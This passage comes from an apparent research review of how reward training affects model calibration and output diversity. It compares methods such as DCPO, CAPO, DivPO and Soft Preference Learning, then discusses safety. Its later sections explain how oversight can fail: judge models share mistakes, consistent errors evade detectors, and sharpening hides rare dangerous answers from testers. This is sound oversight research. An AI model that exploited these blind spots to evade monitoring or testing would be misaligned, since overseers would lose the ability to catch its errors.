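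The same hybrid shows how a reward can influence whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a model trained with the Brier reward loses 0.04 on average by stating either 50% or 90% instead of 70%. With the hybrid, it loses 0.05 by stating 50% and 0.13 by stating 90%, so a model that is unsure of its chance of being right does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues built a series of rewards that favour one direction or the other and trained three small models on them. Rewards that penalised overconfidence less generally produced more of it. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers confounded the measurement.

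All the rewards in that series except correctness alone are maximized by honest confidence. The trained models therefore differ because training stopped before reaching the optimum, while the penalty for each kind of error still mattered. Tan and colleagues compared the rewards after equal numbers of training steps, without matching KL.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and for confidence

Adding a calibration term to the reward can lower accuracy, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers an explanation. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, an update that makes right answers more likely also raises its confidence. Once the model is overconfident, improving calibration requires lowering its confidence, so training for accuracy and training for calibration push shared parameters in opposite directions.

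The proposed method, DCPO, divides each output into two blocks. Tokens in the reasoning and answer receive the usual correctness reward. For the tokens that state a confidence, the reward is the negative of the gap between the stated number and a target. That target is halfway between the correctness of the answer and the average correctness of its group. The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

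| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO adjusted for token confidence | Token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| Correctness and Brier term | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

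DCPO kept the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, while the Brier term lowered accuracy by about four points, a larger drop than Damani and colleagues had found. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

The theory behind the confidence reward is less convincing than the results, because an absolute gap is not a proper scoring rule. If a group's answers are right 70% of the time and the model can't tell which ones are right, the target is 0.85 for the right answers and 0.35 for the wrong ones. The confidence that minimizes the average gap is then 0.85, not 0.70. Using only the group average as the target would make 0.70 optimal, but that version had a higher ECE (0.209) in the experiment.

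No run had a KL penalty, and the runs were not compared at equal KL from the starting model. DCPO and GRPO might still have ended at similar distances, because they reward the reasoning in the same way and the confidence statement is only a few tokens long. If the starting model states a given confidence number one time in twenty, training it to always state that number adds log 20, or about 3 nats, to the KL. A shift of 0.01 nats per token over a typical answer of 1,300 tokens adds 13 nats. A large improvement in stated confidence can therefore account for a small part of the total distance, which is another reason to doubt that the total determines calibration.

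The figures for token probabilities are much less encouraging. The one method that targeted them lowered ECE only from 0.248 to 0.230 and lost nearly three points of accuracy. These figures may also be unreliable, because the paper defines this confidence as the product of all the token probabilities but reports average values of 0.88 to 0.98 for answers of about a thousand tokens. Values that high suggest that the confidence is actually a per-token average, which is as unsuitable for ECE as the one Jin and colleagues used.

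### Repairing the ranking in token probabilities

For that reason, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) set aside ECE in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They measure confidence as the average log-probability per token and compute AUROC over pairs of answers to the same question, a measure they call AUC.

The CAPO paper shows that, to a first approximation, GRPO increases the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers. This average can grow without improving the ranking, because the gap can widen in pairs that are already in order while the misordered pairs stay as they are. CAPO replaces the gap t with the loss log(1 + exp(−t/τ)), which concentrates training on the misordered pairs. With τ = 0.5, a pair in which the right answer leads by 1 nat per token has a weight of 0.12 in the update, and a pair in which it trails by 1 nat has a weight of 0.88.

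On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUC of 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after CAPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.63 and 0.78. Accuracy after CAPO was about the same or better. The better ranking also helped with voting. When Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem and weighted each vote by its probability, the larger model's accuracy on two years of AIME rose from 33.3% to 38.3%, though that is a difference of three problems out of 60.

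The ranking of answers by token probability depends on what training rewards. CAPO uses no KL penalty, but it probably limits how far the model moves, because it ignores right answers to which the starting model gives very low probability and wrong answers to which it gives very high probability. This limit does not seem to explain CAPO's effect on AUC, since adding the same filter to GRPO did not improve AUC, and AUC rose steadily during training under CAPO but fell under GRPO. These results leave open whether changing the reward can also correct the absolute level of the probabilities, because AUC measures only their order.

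### Choosing rare answers that are also good

A reward for variety has to avoid rewarding nonsense, because random text is extremely varied. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this through its choice of training pairs. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary preference training prefers the highest-scoring answer and rejects the lowest-scoring one. The paper's method, DivPO, instead prefers the most unusual answer among those that score above one threshold and rejects the most common answer among those that score below another. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model or made of words that are rare in the pool.

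If a pool has four good character descriptions, three about someone named Emma and one about someone named Ravi, the Ravi description becomes the preferred example even if an Emma description scores slightly higher. Training on such pairs rewards both quality and rarity, which lowers the target term in the entropy formula, the covariance between reward and log π0.

Lanchantin and colleagues report about 46% more diversity in generated characters' attributes and about 75% more in stories, with quality similar to standard methods. The comparison holds quality roughly equal but not KL, so a shorter distance moved could explain the extra diversity. That isn't the obvious explanation, because making rare answers more likely can add a lot of KL. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 contributes 0.46 nats, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 contributes 0.14.

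### Separating entropy from the tie to the starting model

Slocum and colleagues leave the reward alone and separate the two bonuses that the KL penalty ties together. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β as the weight on answers that are likely under π0 and gives the entropy bonus its own weight, α. The optimal model becomes

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α)

The exponent on the raters' odds is now 1/α instead of 1/β, so a developer can lower β to weaken the pull toward the starting model without exaggerating the majority's preference. In the earlier example, 80% of raters prefer an answer that starts with probability 0.1. The standard objective with β = 0.1 raised that probability to 0.99999. With α = 1 and the same β, it rises to 0.76, close to the raters' 80%.

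This is the distribution that results from raising the standard optimum's temperature to α/β, here 10, provided the temperature applies to whole answers. Ordinary sampling applies temperature to one token at a time, and a setting of 10 would produce gibberish. Slocum and colleagues report that their method gives a better trade-off between diversity and quality than ordinary temperature sampling. Their models also solved more hard problems over repeated attempts, expressed a wider range of views and had better-calibrated token probabilities.

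These experiments do not compare models at equal KL, but for optimal models with the same average reward, the mathematics rules out a smaller move from π0 as the reason that some keep more variety than the standard optimum. The theorem in Dymetman's note shows that any other model with the same average reward as the standard optimum must be further from π0. In the earlier example, the starting model gives its outputs probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Suppose the first two outputs are correct. At 90% accuracy, the standard optimum is 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, which has a KL of 0.10 bits and has lost 0.35 bits of entropy. With an entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from π0, the optimum at the same accuracy is 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. This model has moved further, with a KL of 0.18 bits, but has lost only 0.28 bits of entropy.

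Dropping the tie to the original model altogether would be a mistake in a real model, because there are so many meaningless strings that an entropy bonus could spread probability over them. Slocum and colleagues only weaken the tie.

### Penalties based on other divergences

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) presents DPH-RL, which replaces the usual KL(π‖π0) penalty in RLVR with KL(π0‖π) or with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. The penalty uses answers sampled from the starting model before training and grows when their probability falls, which discourages the model from forgetting them. On mathematics and database queries, DPH-RL improved single-attempt accuracy and avoided the usual fall in the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

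CARE-RFT aims to preserve calibration. It found that RLVR without a penalty made models less well calibrated and more prone to invent facts, while the ordinary KL penalty prevented much of this but limited gains in reasoning. CARE-RFT uses a modified divergence that caps the penalty where the model is confident and consistently earns reward. It reports reasoning as good as with unpenalized training and calibration close to the starting model's.

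Neither comparison holds the final KL fixed, and there is much more reason to suspect that these methods work by limiting movement than there was for the Brier term. Both penalties are meant to limit some kind of movement, and both results amount to keeping what the starting model already had. DPH-RL penalizes KL(π0‖π) directly, so we would expect it to succeed if lost variety depended on distance in that direction. Its result would count against the distance claim only if a model trained with DPH-RL kept more variety than an ordinarily trained model at the same KL(π0‖π).

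## Whether lost diversity and calibration matter for safety

A model can do harm because training gave it a bad aim, such as pleasing users at the expense of the truth, or because nobody notices when it is wrong. Losing calibration and diversity mostly makes errors harder to catch, since people catch them partly by looking at a model's confidence and at whether its samples disagree. These two kinds of harm need different evidence and different remedies, but arguments for concern often mix them.

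### Confidence that people and systems act on

People tend to trust confident words. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Across English, French, German and Japanese, they relied on about 65% of the replies that opened with strong certainty.

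Rathi and colleagues separately asked models to answer MMLU questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Multiplying these rates by the reliance rates suggests that people would accept a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time when GPT-4o sounded certain, and about 40% of the time when Llama did. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different questions. The study shows that overconfident wording is dangerous, but it didn't compare models before and after reward training, so it doesn't show how much of that wording the training causes.

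Well-calibrated token probabilities don't help users who never see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answers was much less calibrated than the model's own. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the model's accuracy. Showing users the uncertainty doesn't fully solve this. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that it can make a model seem less accurate and useful, so that people reject good advice along with bad.

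Automated systems can act directly on a model's probabilities. Suppose a moderation system refers a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is below 0.9. If the model is 70% confident and right 70% of the time, a person checks every decision. If training raises its confidence to 93% without making it more accurate, the system acts without review, and 30% of its decisions are still wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that when one model plans and another carries out the plan, an overconfident mistake passes straight into the next step.

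Recalibrating the model by raising the temperature can often undo this kind of sharpening. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested this on general-purpose models working as content moderators. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. After this correction, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to roughly a 90% chance that the model is right.

However, recalibration doesn't change which cases rank as most doubtful, so a team with time to review half the cases would review the same half before and after. That ranking was already useful in *Safety-Flag*. When people took the least confident half, the error rate among the remaining cases was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than when they took a random half.

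Unfamiliar inputs are a more serious problem, because a temperature that suits one set of cases may not suit another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration commonly gets worse when the inputs change. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), adjusting the temperature only partly corrected the calibration of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B on unfamiliar data, and the model's most confident answers remained overconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures for geospatial image classifiers on clear images, then tested them on cloudy ones. One classifier's calibration error on the cloudy images was 0.400 without the adjustment and 0.403 with it.

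Some methods transfer better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.08 after a change of language, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant that did well on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities when moved between mathematics datasets. Developers can therefore recover much of the lost information if they have labelled examples similar to the cases the model will handle. They can be less confident about new kinds of cases, where human review is often most valuable.

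### Mistakes that every sample repeats

A common way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. This works when a model that doesn't know the answer gives varied guesses. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement is a less reliable guide in tuned models.

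*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often ten samples all gave essentially the same answer. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the pretrained model and 28.5% with the tuned one. In a larger test on 790 TruthfulQA questions, tuned-model samples fell into a single group on 40% of questions when grouped by shared word pairs, and on 79% when grouped by embedding. The measured loss of diversity therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same answer.

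When all the samples agree, the disagreement score is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. Token entropy did slightly better on them, with an AUROC of 0.60. It worked better on GSM8K, where keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest token entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Token probabilities can therefore still help identify wrong answers after a model has lost nearly all its variety in meaning.

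Liu attributes the loss to DPO. In the Zephyr models, built on Mistral-7B, the share of questions with a single group was 0% after pretraining, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. These effects are small, though, and the share was only 0.5% in Tülu 3, which also went through DPO and then RLVR. The much larger change in Qwen3 covers all of its post-training. Reward training can contribute to the loss, but the training recipe seems to matter a great deal.

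Making models larger may not reduce the errors they repeat consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made self-consistent errors about as often as smaller ones, or slightly more often, though they made far fewer other errors.

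Semantic entropy separated ordinary errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The definition almost guarantees this failure, since an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree. Detectors that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more worrying. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a classifier that used the model's internal activations and was trained on a different dataset scored 0.91 on ordinary errors and 0.73 on self-consistent ones.

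Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. A pretrained model that had learned a popular myth might repeat it just as reliably. As a partial remedy, they propose consulting a second model. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a second model's activations raised the classifier's score in the Llama-3.1-8B test from 0.73 to 0.83.

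### When different models fail together

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. If two models with 90% accuracy made mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, it is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure, CAPA, refines this calculation by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, so it also distinguishes between different wrong answers.

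Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as correct and 67% of answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

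They then compared 130 models within bands of similar accuracy and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for pretrained ones. In a smaller comparison, the similarity between Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was 0.04 for the pretrained versions and 0.17 for the tuned ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data, in which case imitation would be at least partly responsible for the increase.

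Sharpening could also explain some of the difference between pretrained and tuned models, because CAPA depends on the probabilities models give to each option. Suppose two models favour the same option on every two-option question, give it a probability of 0.7 and are right 70% of the time. Their CAPA is 0.14. Cubing both models' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises it to 0.69 without changing either model's favoured answers. Sharpening alone doesn't explain the trend with capability, which also appears when Goel and colleagues count only each model's top answer.

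The best-known evidence that different models answer open-ended requests similarly is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 requests to 25 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. The average embedding similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues describe this similarity as a long-term safety risk because repeated exposure to similar text could make people's own thinking more uniform.

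Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original paper's similarity scores are less dramatic than they look. The original paper compares them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in the original study. Some unusual similarity remains, but much of the raw score comes from answering the same request.

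Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original paper's main example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. In that paper's data, 90% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The answers were therefore highly concentrated, but mostly in one cluster rather than two. Nobody knows whether people would give much more varied answers, as comparing time to a river is an ancient habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

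Jiang and colleagues also leave the cause open, listing pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities. They worry that uniform answers could narrow human thought even if every answer were good, which is a separate concern from error detection. The findings of Goel and colleagues matter more for the safety of AI systems that check one another. Two models that repeat each other's metaphors may still catch each other's factual errors, but when a judge shares a model's mistakes, the judge's approval is less informative than it seems.

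### One answer to a contested question

Some questions have no correct answer to check for. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Suppose a reward reproduces these shares exactly and the starting model gives the four options equal probability. With β at 0.1, the optimal model raises each share to the tenth power and rescales, so it recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

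This harm comes from a wrong aim, even if nobody intended it, because the objective turns a modest majority into near certainty. The narrowing can also destroy information. A researcher who sampled this model a thousand times to estimate public opinion would probably conclude that everyone agreed. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* notes that narrowed models are worse at simulating diverse populations, which makes them less useful for social science.

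But low diversity misrepresents opinion only when each answer takes a side. A model could instead describe all four options and the case for each every time someone asked. Its answers would have almost no diversity, yet each user would learn more about the disagreement than from one option drawn at random.

The survey figures are hypothetical, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how far deployed models distort opinion. The closest real evidence is about reward models. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. A model trained on such scores might learn to strongly prefer one answer even when people are divided or think several are equally good.

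Part of that drop is probably statistical. If answer quality has a standard deviation of 1 and a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, its scores correlate with quality at 0.89. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.51. Averages of human ratings are also noisier when raters disagree. A stronger test would ask a model real survey questions before and after reward training and compare both sets of answers with the public's.

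### What a narrower model can do better

Losing output diversity can make a model safer when the lost outputs are harmful. Suppose a model agrees to help with a dangerous request 10% of the time. Someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting help at least once. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 2%.

A model that refuses reliably has low entropy in its decisions, but not necessarily in its wording. A model that always refused, but chose evenly among 100 phrasings, would have an entropy of 4.6 nats, while one that refused every harmless request in the same words would have an entropy of zero. An entropy figure therefore needs a description of what varies.

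Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers, though Karouzos and colleagues found that the share varied greatly between tasks. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives a related reason why developers tolerate narrowing. Narrowing often makes a model's default output much better, and its drawback is visible only to someone who compares many outputs.

Neither loss is evidence that a model has a harmful aim. An overconfident model may still be trying to answer correctly. A model can also be well calibrated without trying to answer correctly, like the one that Damani and colleagues rewarded for calibration alone. To judge whether a model seeks power or deceives its developers, we need evidence about what its training rewards and how it behaves. Poor calibration and low diversity could still make such behaviour harder to find.

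### A bad answer that becomes hard to find

Suppose a model responds to a certain prompt with a good answer 99% of the time and a dangerous one 1% of the time. Cubing and rescaling the probabilities makes the dangerous answer roughly ten thousand times rarer, about one in a million, even though the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.01 nats.

| | Original model | Sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
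| Probability of the dangerous answer | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Average number in a million uses | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing it in 300 test samples | 95% | 0.03% |
| Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | 300 | 2.9 million |

Without testing, sharpening makes the model safer on this prompt because it cuts the rate of the dangerous answer from 1% to one in a million. Enough testing can reverse this. Suppose that a developer who sees the dangerous answer once can remove it completely. With 300 samples, the developer has a 5% chance of missing it in the original model, so the average rate after testing is about 1 in 2,000. The developer will almost certainly miss it in the sharpened model, but the rate there is still only one in a million. Beyond about 900 samples, the original model is safer on average, because the developer almost always finds the 1% answer and still almost always misses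 the rarer one.

Sharpening helps here only because the good answer was already the most likely one. If the dangerous answer had started at 60%, cubing would have raised it to 77%. Cubing also doesn't always make a rare answer rarer. If the other 99% had been split evenly among 99 good answers, the dangerous one would have stayed at 1%.

The 1% could also be an average over prompts. A model might give a dangerous answer every time to one prompt in a hundred and never to the others. Sharpening would then change nothing, and repeating a single prompt 300 times would be a poor test. Testers would need to vary the prompts, and doing so matters more as a model's answers to each prompt become more predictable.

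A developer with access to the model's probabilities can look for a one-in-a-million dangerous answer more efficiently than by repeated sampling. If the good and dangerous answers differ in a single token, sampling that token at a temperature of 3 restores the dangerous answer's probability to 1%. A developer who already suspects a particular answer can also compute its probability directly. Outside testers who see only text and cannot change the temperature can do neither. A failure that nobody suspects may also be hard to find, because it may be far down a long list of possible outputs.

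A model with good average calibration could still fail in this way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that frontier models can take actions at very low probabilities, which standard calibration measures miss. An action that a model takes once in a million runs barely affects its expected calibration error, even if the action would do great damage.
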